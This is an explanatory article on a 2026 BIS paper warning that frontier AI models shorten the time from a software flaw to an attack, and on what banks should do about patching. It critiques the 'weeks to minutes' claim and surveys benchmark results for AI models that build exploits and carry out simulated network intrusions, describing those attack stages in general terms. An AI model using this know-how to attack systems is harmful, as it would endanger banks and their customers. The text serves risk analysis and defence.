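# The 2026 BIS warning that AI leaves banks minutes to fix software flaws

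## What did the BIS paper say?

On 9 September 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks based in Basel, Switzerland, published a paper on what artificial intelligence means for the cyber security of banks and insurers. In *When machines attack*, Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) argued that the most capable AI models can now find weaknesses in software and build attacks on them unaided, and that a bank which repairs its software on a fixed schedule will often repair it too late. They wrote that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack had fallen "from weeks to minutes", which is not quite the same as saying that AI leaves banks minutes to fix software flaws.

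The BIS, founded in 1930, belongs to 63 central banks and monetary authorities whose countries account for about 95% of world GDP. It gives central banks a place to confer, does research for them and acts as their bank. Its Financial Stability Institute (FSI), set up in 1998, produced the paper. According to the BIS's *About the FSI*, the institute's job is to help supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and other financial firms, apply global standards and sound practice.

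National authorities, not the BIS or the FSI, regulate banks, and in the euro area they share that power with the European Central Bank. The BIS hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors agree on international standards, but the BIS says the committee's decisions have no legal force. The committee relies on its members' commitments to carry them out at home.

The paper was number 28 in the FSI's occasional paper series, which is even further removed from formal rules. It carries a notice that the views in it are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS, its member central banks or the standard-setting bodies in Basel, so "the BIS has warned" is a loose description. Any weight the paper has comes from its likely readers, since the FSI's advisory board includes the heads of banking supervision at the US Federal Reserve and the European Central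 Bank, and the governors of the central banks of China, Japan and India.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

In a made-up example, a bank runs its online banking site on web server software it bought from another company. A mistake in the software lets a visitor make the server run part of an overlong page address as a command. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness that an attacker could use. It may exist for years without harming anyone.

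Then somebody writes a short script that sends exactly the right address and takes control of the server. The script is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do harm. When the company that makes the program learns of the flaw, it corrects the code and sends its customers the new version. That correction is a patch, and it protects the bank only once it is installed on every server that runs the program. A flaw that the company does not yet know about is a zero-day, and no patch exists for it.

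A bank is in danger during the exposure window, the time when an attacker could use a flaw that the bank has not yet fixed. The window depends on how long the attacker takes to develop a working exploit after finding the flaw, and how long the bank takes to fix every server after the patch is released. These two periods may start at different times.

### The Mythos announcement

Regulators had for some years made banks hold capital against losses from cyber attacks, but the alarm of 2026 arose from a specific AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. The AI company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said in the same document that it would not release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, and had developed many exploits without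 human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of companies that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers got models of similar ability.

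On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large US banks to the Treasury at short notice. The group included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television and said it was meant to make sure the bankers knew of the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives that Friday.

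None of the examples Anthropic had published specifically concerned a financial institution. Bloomberg noted that the closest was an attack on a web browser that let a hacker's site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank's. The officials were applying reasoning about software in general to banks, which use much the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

In *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin of 20 July, Aldasoro, Auer, Frost and colleagues (2026) judged that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. On 31 August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*,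 reported that Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI (the most capable models available at a given date) the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system.

When the FSI paper appeared nine days later, Mythos Preview was no longer the newest model of its kind. Anthropic had publicly released a successor, Claude Fable 5, in June with safeguards against cyber misuse, and had reserved a more permissive version, Mythos 5, for vetted users. The paper covers a class of models, some of them already on sale.

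### From faster attacks to faster repairs

Crisanto, Currat and Yong first discuss Mythos Preview's autonomy. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find zero-days. They argue that Mythos Preview's advance was in turning flaws into working exploits. In a test built from 898 instances of real flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (about 17%) and Opus 4.6 on 15 (about 2%).

The BIS paper does not treat such scores as proof that AI can break into a well-defended bank. The simulated networks used to test the models had no active defenders and fewer machines and users than a real company. An exploit is also only one part of an attack, because the attacker must still pick a target, get in, stay in and avoid notice. The paper says AI mainly cuts the time and effort that existing methods take. It is less cautious when it repeats a forecast by the security company CrowdStrike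 that the next six months will bring more newly found flaws than the last 30 years. It cites the page of a CrowdStrike partner programme for this forecast, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the threat it is forecasting.

In periodic assessments, banks scan their systems for known flaws at set intervals. In scheduled patching, they install all the patches released since the last round together, usually when an interruption would do little damage. The authors write that such approaches "are increasingly considered insufficient" now that AI can shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. This statement comes from their survey of what financial authorities have told banks, so they are describing a shift in official opinion and have not measured how scheduled patching performs.

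The reasoning holds up with round numbers, though. Suppose a bank installs patches every 30 days and software makers release them at random times in between, so a patch waits 15 days on average. Suppose also that attackers start work on the day of the release. If they need 21 days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed only when a patch waits longer than that, which happens for three patches in ten, and the average exposure across all patches is about a day and a third. If they need one hour, the bank is exposed for practically every patch, and the average is almost 15 days. The bank's schedule is the same in both cases, and it was tolerable only because attackers were slow.

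Crisanto, Currat and Yong conclude that frontier models "materially increase the likelihood of breach". Their main statistic comes from the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2026 report found that 31% of data breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, compared with 13% that began with the abuse of login credentials, previously the most common starting point. The figure covers many kinds of organisations and shows that unpatched software is a common way in, but it does not show on its own that AI led attackers to use it.

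Dependence on shared suppliers makes the problem worse. Many banks use the same cloud companies, software vendors and AI developers, so a problem at one supplier can affect many banks at once. The paper also describes "sovereign access risk", the risk that a government's decision may cut off foreign firms from a model they rely on. Its timeline of the year includes an example. On 12 June, a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all non-US citizens until 1 July. A bank outside the United States that had built its defences around either model could have lost access for nearly three weeks.

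The authors' recommendation is conservative. They write that frontier AI "does not fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience". Banks should continue the work already covered by existing standards, such as installing patches, controlling who can log in to what, writing secure software and rehearsing recovery, but do it faster and more continuously. Since some attacks will still succeed, restoring critical services quickly matters as much as keeping intruders out. The authors found financial authorities in about a dozen jurisdictions taking a similar approach, tightening what they expect under current rules while leaving the rules mostly unchanged.

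They do want some additions where a bank runs its own AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions by themselves. These include an inventory of the agents, logs of what they do, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop the agents. AI can also help a bank find its own flaws and spot intruders sooner, but the authors warn that a bank that has neglected the basics should not expect AI tools to make up for it. They leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Following the Bank of England, they say this depends on how much further the technology improves, how soon attackers get the best models and how quickly firms find and fix their flaws.

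### Minutes or hours

The headline is based on a sentence in the middle of the paper, in a passage on what the new models can do: "The window between vulnerability discovery and exploitation has narrowed from weeks to minutes." The sentence's footnote cites a banking industry association on the case for patching outside the usual maintenance hours, and contains no measurement of the window.

That window runs from the discovery of a flaw to an attacker's exploit, and does not include the bank's repair. The sentence also doesn't specify who has to discover the flaw for the window to start, which matters a good deal for the web server in the example. If an attacker finds the flaw first, the minutes may run out before the bank or the software's maker knows about it, and the bank could not meet any deadline because no patch would exist. If the maker finds it first and issues a patch, the bank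 has to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. Even so, the existence of an exploit does not mean that someone has used it against this bank.

The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the window. The abstract describes it as "collapsing" but gives no figure. The concluding remarks, which call for banks, supervisors and technology companies to share information promptly, say it "may be measured in hours". That is much longer than minutes, and "may be" is weaker than "has narrowed". In discussing how fast firms might have to make repairs, the paper cites voluntary guidance from a British industry group that expects the time to shrink from weeks to days and, in some cases, hours. That passage does not call for banks to patch in minutes.

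When New Zealand's central bank cited the paper in its November financial stability report, News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026) quoted the paper's stronger claim, "weeks to minutes", in full but left out the later remark about hours. The outlet's headline used the more careful phrase "less time to fix flaws". According to News Wire, the central bank was also more careful, telling institutions that they had less time to detect threats, apply fixes and contain attacks. That is a fair inference from the paper and doesn't depend on a specific number.

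Whether attackers need minutes or hours to produce an exploit hardly affects the argument against scheduled patching. For the bank with the 30-day cycle, average exposure is 15 days if attackers have an exploit ten minutes after a patch comes out, and about 14.6 days if they need ten hours. The difference matters more for a bank that can patch within a day, because a ten-hour delay would cover much of the time it needs, while a ten-minute delay would cover almost none.

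## What does "minutes" measure, and how fast are flaws exploited in practice?

Security companies and regulators publish many figures for the speed of cyber attacks, but most measure something other than the window in the BIS sentence. In the earlier web server example, with invented dates, a researcher finds the flaw on 1 March and tells the software's maker, which releases a patch on 20 March. A criminal group has a working exploit by 22 March, and on 25 March it carries out the first known attack on any user of the software. At 9:00 on 2 April the group breaks into the bank's server, and at 9:29 it reaches a second machine in the bank's network. The bank finishes installing the patch on 10 April.

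| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Length in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to exploit | Someone finds the flaw | Someone has a working exploit | 21 days |
| Time to exploit | The maker releases a patch | Attackers first use the flaw against anyone, as far as is known | 5 days |
| Remediation time | The maker releases a patch | The bank has fixed every affected system | 21 days |
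| Breakout time | An intruder enters the network | The intruder reaches a second system | 29 minutes |

"Exploitation" in the BIS sentence can mean building an exploit or using one, so the window here is either 21 or 24 days.

These intervals need not shrink together. The group probably learned of the flaw from the patch, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker corrected. If AI had let the group finish its exploit and attack ten minutes after the patch came out, the time to exploit would have dropped from five days to ten minutes. But the time from discovery to exploit would have dropped only from 21 days to 19, because the researcher and the maker had already spent 19 days on the flaw in private.

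Repair time also depends on when a repair counts as finished. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), from the Dubai financial regulator (DFSA), has a section on "time to verified exposure reduction", a measure that ends when a firm has checked that its exposure fell. A bank that stops counting when it installs the patch will report a shorter time for the same work.

### The trail behind "weeks to minutes"

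The footnote to the BIS sentence cites a 2026 staff paper, *Speed, Scale and Systemic Risk*, by the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a banking association. It credits the IIF with the case for patching outside maintenance hours and the view that planned downtime is responsible security practice, not a failure. That advice would make sense whether attackers needed minutes, hours or several days.

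The IIF is a trade body for about 400 financial institutions from more than 60 countries and territories. Its members would gain if supervisors became more relaxed about planned outages, so independent evidence would be useful, though the argument may still be right. In July 2026 the IIF's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board on the use of AI in finance, repeated the board's observation that AI is speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, without quantifying the change.

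The "weeks" in the BIS sentence have a plausible source in earlier research. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI affects organisations with weak defences, cites a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. The same study found that the specialists who did this work fell behind the field after about three years. Few people could do it, and banks could count on them being slow. The three weeks are measured from a known flaw to a working exploit, so they are a fair baseline for the BIS comparison if "exploitation" means building the exploit rather than using it.

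The "minutes" part of the warning is harder to support from the BIS paper's own evidence. For the exploit-building test with Mythos Preview, *When machines attack* reports how often the models succeeded but not how long each exploit took. The models also started with evidence that a particular flaw existed, so they didn't have to discover it.

Crisanto, Currat and Yong also cite an estimate by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had recently been doubling about every 4.7 months. They argue that defenders will have less time if the time needed for difficult tasks keeps dropping. The institute's estimate doesn't measure that drop, because it grades tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. A model that moves up from eight-hour tasks to sixteen-hour tasks has become more capable,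 but not necessarily quicker at either.

The paper gives only one rough timing from a real attack, in its case study of a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. The security company Gambit Security found that AI helped the attacker tailor exploits "in hours rather than days or weeks". This was before the release of Mythos Preview, and newer models may well be faster.

Similar figures were already circulating when the FSI staff wrote. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, had issued a warning dated 25 June. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now* (2026) quotes the warning as saying that frontier AI can turn IT weaknesses into weapons in "a matter of minutes or hours". The BIS paper lists the ESRB warning among the official responses to frontier AI but does not cite it for the length of the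 window. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) treats faster discovery of flaws and the "collapse of defensive time buffers" under separate headings. This distinction is useful because attackers who find more flaws do not necessarily exploit each one sooner.

*Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, says that time to exploit could shrink to hours or minutes, relying on Anthropic and an executive at the network company Cisco. Anthropic built the model in question, and Cisco was one of the first companies to get access to it. Kevin Jones, the security chief of the drug and chemicals company Bayer, gave a more modest estimate at a trade conference. He said that IT vendors, including the largest cloud companies, believed the mean time to exploit had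 gone from days to hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*.

All of these people think attackers are getting faster, and several are well placed to know. But they are passing on judgements, some second-hand, and minutes and hours differ by a factor of up to sixty. Most are also describing what the best models can do with some flaws, or soon could. When the BIS authors write that the window "has narrowed", they move from what models can do to what usually happens, and they would need data on attacks to support that.

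### Minutes and seconds inside the network

The BIS paper contains one measured figure in minutes, which could easily be mistaken for support for the headline. The paper cites CrowdStrike's finding that the average breakout time in criminal attacks fell to 29 minutes in 2025. It describes this as a 65% increase in speed over the previous year, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024 (29 × 1.65), so the time itself fell by about 40%.

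Breakout time starts once an intruder is inside, and the intruder may have entered with a stolen password, without exploiting a software flaw. The 29-minute figure is the average time a bank has to notice the intruder and cut off the first machine before the intruder reaches others. It does not measure how soon a bank must install a patch, and a bank that patched every system within half an hour could still be breached by someone with a stolen password.

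Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins, reports an even smaller number. In many criminal attacks, one group gets into a network and then passes the access to another, which steals the data or locks the files for ransom. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's annual report, that the median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group now often installing the second group's tools during the initial infection, which leaves little to hand over. The first group usually gets in through malicious advertisements or by tricking people into infecting their own machines, and neither the break-in nor the quick hand-off requires AI or a newly found flaw.

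Although some intervals are shrinking, intruders are spending longer in networks before anyone notices. Mandiant's median for this period, called dwell time, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, which Kutscher attributes to attackers getting better at avoiding detection. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers were hired under false pretences. A single figure for "the speed of attacks" would therefore combine ransom attacks, which benefit from speed, with espionage, which benefits from going unnoticed.

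### When the first attack comes before the patch

Mandiant's time-to-exploit series is the best-known measure of how soon attackers exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means the first known attack came before the patch, so the attackers were using a zero-day.

The mean can mislead, as five invented flaws show. Attackers first use them 60 days before the patch, 20 days before it, on the day of the patch, 5 days after it and 40 days after it:

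mean = (−60 − 20 + 0 + 5 + 40) / 5 = −7 days

The median is 0. So a set of flaws can have the mean that Mandiant reports for 2025 even though two of the five were exploited only after the patch, one of them almost six weeks later. Kutscher takes the −7 to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but a mean can't establish it. In the example, two of the five flaws were exploited before the patch, and one of them, at −60, accounts for most of the negative total.

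The same example shows how hard it would be to see the effect of AI in such a series. Suppose AI lets attackers use each of the last two flaws ten minutes after the patch instead of 5 and 40 days after it. The mean drops from −7 to about −16, while the median stays at 0. The mean would drop by about the same amount if attackers kept their old pace after patches but used one zero-day in secret for 45 days longer, so an analyst who saw only the mean could not tell which had happened. The difference matters to a bank because it can respond to faster attacks after a patch by patching faster, but it can't do that for a flaw with no patch.

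Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that fall had occurred by 2024, well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. He links the latest fall to espionage groups that attack routers and the devices through which staff connect from outside. Ordinary monitoring software usually does not run on these devices, so an attacker can use a zero-day there for a long time. Banks had therefore lost much of their head start before the models in the BIS paper existed, and the series cannot confirm that AI caused the rest of the loss.

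Mandiant rightly calls the figure an estimate. The date of the first attack is based on the traces investigators find, and a trace found later can move it back by months. The report as a whole draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but Mandiant's investigators see only the attacks that somebody detected and thought serious enough to investigate.

Illumio, which sells tools for limiting how far an intruder can move, cites a more dramatic series in its blog post *The race to stop AI from turning vulnerabilities into breaches*. The series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that puts the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at about ten months in 2021 and three hours in 2026. Disclosure is when the flaw becomes public, which can happen before, with or after the patch, so the three hours don't contradict Mandiant's −7 days.

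The tracker's figures may exaggerate the fall, though. If it groups flaws by the year they were disclosed, the 2026 figure so far includes only flaws that attackers exploited quickly, since a flaw disclosed in June 2026 cannot yet have a delay of ten months. That figure will rise as slower attacks are recorded, while the 2021 figure already includes attacks that came up to five years after disclosure. This effect is unlikely to account for all of a drop from months to hours.

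### Flaws that nobody attacks

Time to exploit can be calculated only for flaws that someone attacked. Suppose 1,000 flaws affect a bank's software in a year and attackers exploit 14 of them. A mean time to exploit of −7 days, or a median of three hours, would leave out the 986 flaws that attackers never exploited.

Even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, they would exploit twice as many if the total doubled and the share stayed the same. Martin noted that software makers were issuing visibly more patches, so the total may be growing. The true share is also probably higher than any count shows, because counts include only exploitation that somebody noticed, and recent flaws may yet be exploited.

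The bank in the illustration can't ignore the other 986 flaws either, because on the day of a patch it doesn't know which flaws attackers will choose. If it fixes a random 900 of the 1,000 in time, the chance that it has fixed all 14 that attackers use is about 0.9 to the 14th power, or 23%. It would still have about a three in four chance of leaving at least one of those 14 open.

Real banks do better than this by choosing which flaws to fix first, and one of the best clues is that attackers are already using a flaw elsewhere. This clue is much less useful when attacks are faster. If attackers need three weeks to exploit a flaw, a bank can watch for the first reports and hurry only for the few flaws that appear in them, but if attackers need an hour, the first report may describe an attack on the bank itself. Jones told the conference that companies normally give themselves seven to ten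 days after a patch comes out if they know of no public exploit. That allowance assumes that an exploit is less likely to appear in the following week if there is none on the first day.

### How often a flaw is the way in

Figures on how break-ins start indicate how much a bank could gain from better patching, which is a separate question from how fast flaws are exploited. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with exploited flaws, making them the most common starting point for the first time in its series of reports. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* cited this change as one reason to patch faster.

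Kutscher reports that exploits opened 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, almost the same share as in Verizon's data, and that they had been the most common way in for six years running. So the change that looks like a turning point of 2026 in Verizon's data appeared years earlier in Mandiant's. The two companies examine different sets of incidents and may classify them differently.

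Mandiant found that the most common way in after exploits was voice phishing (11%), in which the attacker talks someone into giving access over the telephone. Access left over from an earlier break-in (10%) and email phishing (6%) followed. Ransomware attacks most often began with an earlier break-in (30%, twice the share in 2024). Finance had been the most frequent target for two years, but in 2025 it was second, with 14.6% of cases, behind technology at 17%. The figures for ways in cover all sectors, and the mix may be different for banks, which spend heavily on security.

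Neither the 31% nor the 32% figure measures time. A break-in through a flaw left unpatched for five years counts the same as one through a zero-day. Faster patching would have prevented the first but not the second, at least on the day it happened. The BIS paper describes all of Verizon's 31% as "unpatched software", although the figure includes both kinds of break-in, so the paper probably overstates how many breaches faster patching would have prevented. About two thirds of the breaches didn't begin with an exploited software flaw.

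### How the bank's own delay adds to the exposure

The intervals come together in a simple formula. Counting both times from the release of the patch,

exposure = max(0, remediation time − time to exploit)

The "max" sets the exposure to zero, rather than a negative number, when a bank finishes its repair before the first attack. In the web server example, the bank took 21 days to repair and the first attack came after 5, so the bank was exposed for 16 days, from 25 March to 10 April. If the first attack had come ten minutes after the patch, the bank would have been exposed for almost 21 days.

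The following table gives the result for some other combinations, all of them illustrations.

| Time to exploit | Repair in 1 day | Repair in 7 days | Repair in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 days (a zero-day) | 21 days | 27 days | 41 days |
| 10 minutes | almost 1 day | almost 7 days | almost 21 days |
| 5 days | 0 | 2 days | 16 days |
| 40 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the bank that needs 21 days to patch, exposure grows by five days when attackers go from needing five days to needing ten minutes. The other 16 days were already there because of the bank's own delay. Cutting its patching time to seven days would remove 14 days of exposure, whether attackers need five days or ten minutes. Once attackers need only minutes after a patch is released, they gain almost nothing by getting faster, and nearly all the remaining exposure is the time the bank takes to patch.

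Fast attackers also remove a bank's chance of avoiding exposure altogether. When attackers needed 40 days to exploit a flaw, a bank that repaired it in 21 days was as safe as one that took 7. When they need only ten minutes, no bank with thousands of machines can repair them all in time, so every day saved shortens the exposure. The same investment in faster repair therefore reduces exposure more than it used to.

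For zero-days, the formula includes days before the patch existed, when the bank could not have installed it. If the first attack comes 20 days before the patch and the bank takes 21 days to install it, the exposure is 41 days, and faster patching could not have shortened the first 20. Installing the patch still ends the exposure, so a bank that did so within a day would have been exposed for 21 days instead of 41.

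Exposure in this sense is an upper limit on the danger. The first known attack on a flaw is usually against someone else, and days or months may pass before anyone tries it on a particular bank. The formula also treats the bank as fully exposed until it has fixed its last machine. A bank that patches its internet-facing servers on the second day and spends the remaining 19 days on machines that outsiders can't reach is at much lower risk than one that works in the opposite order, but both have the same remediation time.

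## How does AI shorten the path from a flaw to an attack?

AI takes over skilled work that used to slow attackers down, and its largest measured gains are in turning known flaws into exploits. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, on crashes that an earlier model had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the new model produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5, from June. The test left out the outer defences that confine a hijacked web page to a small part of the computer, so none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's machine by itself.

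In the same month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced GPT-6 Astra. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

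The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days but solved fewer than half of the medium and hard challenges and none in the hardest group. These results are compatible with OpenAI's label, since "many" protected systems can be far fewer than most. On another Irregular test, the model's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

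The BIS paper's test scores come from models released in the spring, so they were lower than what the best models could achieve by the time the paper appeared.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first has to find a flaw in the bank's web server from the earlier example. Researchers have long found flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can also read the code, pick out likely mistakes and run the program to check them.

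Recent models have improved little at finding flaws. Anthropic gave three of them about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, all fully patched, with no hint of where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 produced at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. Anthropic had picked starting points where crashes were known to be possible, so these rates don't apply to software in general and may be near the maximum for this test. The models differed more in how often they could go beyond a crash. Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

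The model succeeded against 17 of 830 targets, or about 2%, compared with 98% of its attempts in the Firefox test. In the Firefox test, it could look through 50 groups of known crashes and choose the most promising. A patch also gives an attacker good information about a flaw, which is a much better starting point than having none.

Once the server software's maker releases its patch, an attacker doesn't have to search for the flaw and can have a model work out the mistake from the changed code. ExploitBench, a test that starts at about this point, gives a model 41 repaired flaws and their patches. The flaws are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and the usual defences are on.

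*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by the Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. The other models they ran never did. Mythos 5.1 later did so in 222 of 410 runs, and OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 100%. ExploitBench is closer than the other tests to the situation on the day of a patch, but it limits the number of turns models take rather than their time, so it doesn't show whether the work takes minutes or hours.

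Building the exploit is usually the hard part, because an attacker has to make the program go wrong in a chosen way rather than just crash. Modern software makes this difficult, for instance by shuffling where it keeps things in memory so that an attacker can't predict their locations. The exploit also needs to be reliable, because an attacker may get only one try before somebody notices. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that worked almost every time, using a plan that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

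Attackers often have to combine several minor weaknesses. One might reveal where a program stores its data, and another might let the attacker change a small part of it. Finding weaknesses that work together takes patience and a good memory for detail, and an AI model can try many combinations with little effort from the attacker. A bank that rushes to fix only the flaws rated severe could leave every weakness in such a combination unfixed.

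After breaking into the server, the attacker still has to reach something valuable. This means exploring the network, collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attacker can do much of this with ordinary administrative tools, without needing a new flaw.

### Why software suits these models

According to *A Mythos moment?*, AI is so good at this work because each stage produces output that a machine can read, such as an error message, a log or a piece of code. The model can immediately check whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one. A person can do the same, but more slowly.

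The same feedback helps during training. Developers can check automatically whether an exploit works, which is harder to do for most kinds of office work. They can therefore train a model on thousands of flaws without a human marking its answers.

Some parts of an attack lack this feedback. An intruder gets no error message when a bank's security staff notice something odd and quietly watch, and can't look up in a log which of a hundred banks would be the best target. AI should therefore speed up building exploits more than choosing targets or staying hidden, although the tests so far mostly measure exploit-building. Banks can use the feedback too, by checking just as quickly whether a known exploit still works after a repair.

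### What a 17% success rate means

The BIS paper relies on an exploit-building test called *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at several universities created with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 898 cases based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

For each case, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but no patch. It has two hours to make the target run unauthorised code and fetch a secret it could not otherwise reach. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%) and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15 (2%).

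The 17% success rate matters partly because the rate was only 2% two months earlier. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the count of successes rose about tenfold in that time. Attackers also don't need a high success rate. In the earlier illustration, they exploited 14 of the 1,000 flaws that affected a bank in a year. A tool that worked on 17% of those flaws would give them 170 to use, and they could run it on every new flaw without first deciding which ones deserved a specialist's time.

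In some respects the score is too low. Each model had one attempt per case, and Mythos Preview ran out of time in 24% of them. With a six-hour limit, it was still adding exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes. The score also leaves out 69 cases in which Mythos Preview fetched the secret by using a different flaw from the one it was given, which an attacker would count as a success. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited at all, but all the models together, including the longer runs, exploited 239.

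When Wang and colleagues reran the successful cases with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120. For Mythos Preview, that is about 5% of the whole set. This is a better guide to a well-run bank than the 17% without those defences, though it is still more than three times the share of flaws that attackers exploited in the illustration.

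The models had source code, which attackers often lack for commercial software. The set includes no flaws in Windows or phone software. An exploit is only one part of an attack, so neither percentage is the chance of breaking into a bank.

Wang and colleagues also found that successful attempts took an average of 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 50 minutes for GPT-5.5. The BIS paper leaves out these times, but they are the closest thing to a measurement behind "weeks to minutes". Both are far shorter than the three weeks that human specialists needed in the 2017 study.

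The comparison overstates the models' advantage, though. The two-hour limit excluded slower successes, so the average could never have exceeded 120 minutes. The models attacked software with its defences off, whereas the specialists were presumably writing exploits for software that had them on. The average also leaves out most cases, because the models failed in them. The BIS could fairly have said that by spring 2026 the best models could build exploits for some known flaws in about an hour.

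### Getting through a network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks and longer attacks separately. In each of its 95 short tasks, the model has to retrieve a piece of text hidden behind a planted weakness. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports success rates of 52.4% for the slightly older GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

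Although GPT-5.5 has a narrow lead here, the research group Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. It notes that many of the tests first used to compare the two models were too easy to show a difference between them.

GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a task that involved working out how an unfamiliar program functions, Digital Today reported, while AISI thought an expert might need about 12 hours. That is roughly 70 times as fast, though the comparison covers only one task, which the model was able to solve.

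To test AI models on longer attacks, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must take data from a protected database, which requires 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. By August 2026, four publicly released closed models, which people can use only through the developer, had completed the attack. The best model succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

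Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on a power plant's control systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

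The simulated network is designed to be an easy target. It has no active defenders, and the test does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and has since said that it is adding active defences to its tests. But the simulation resembles a neglected part of a large bank's network, such as a newly bought subsidiary that the bank has not yet brought up to standard.

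### How fast the models are improving

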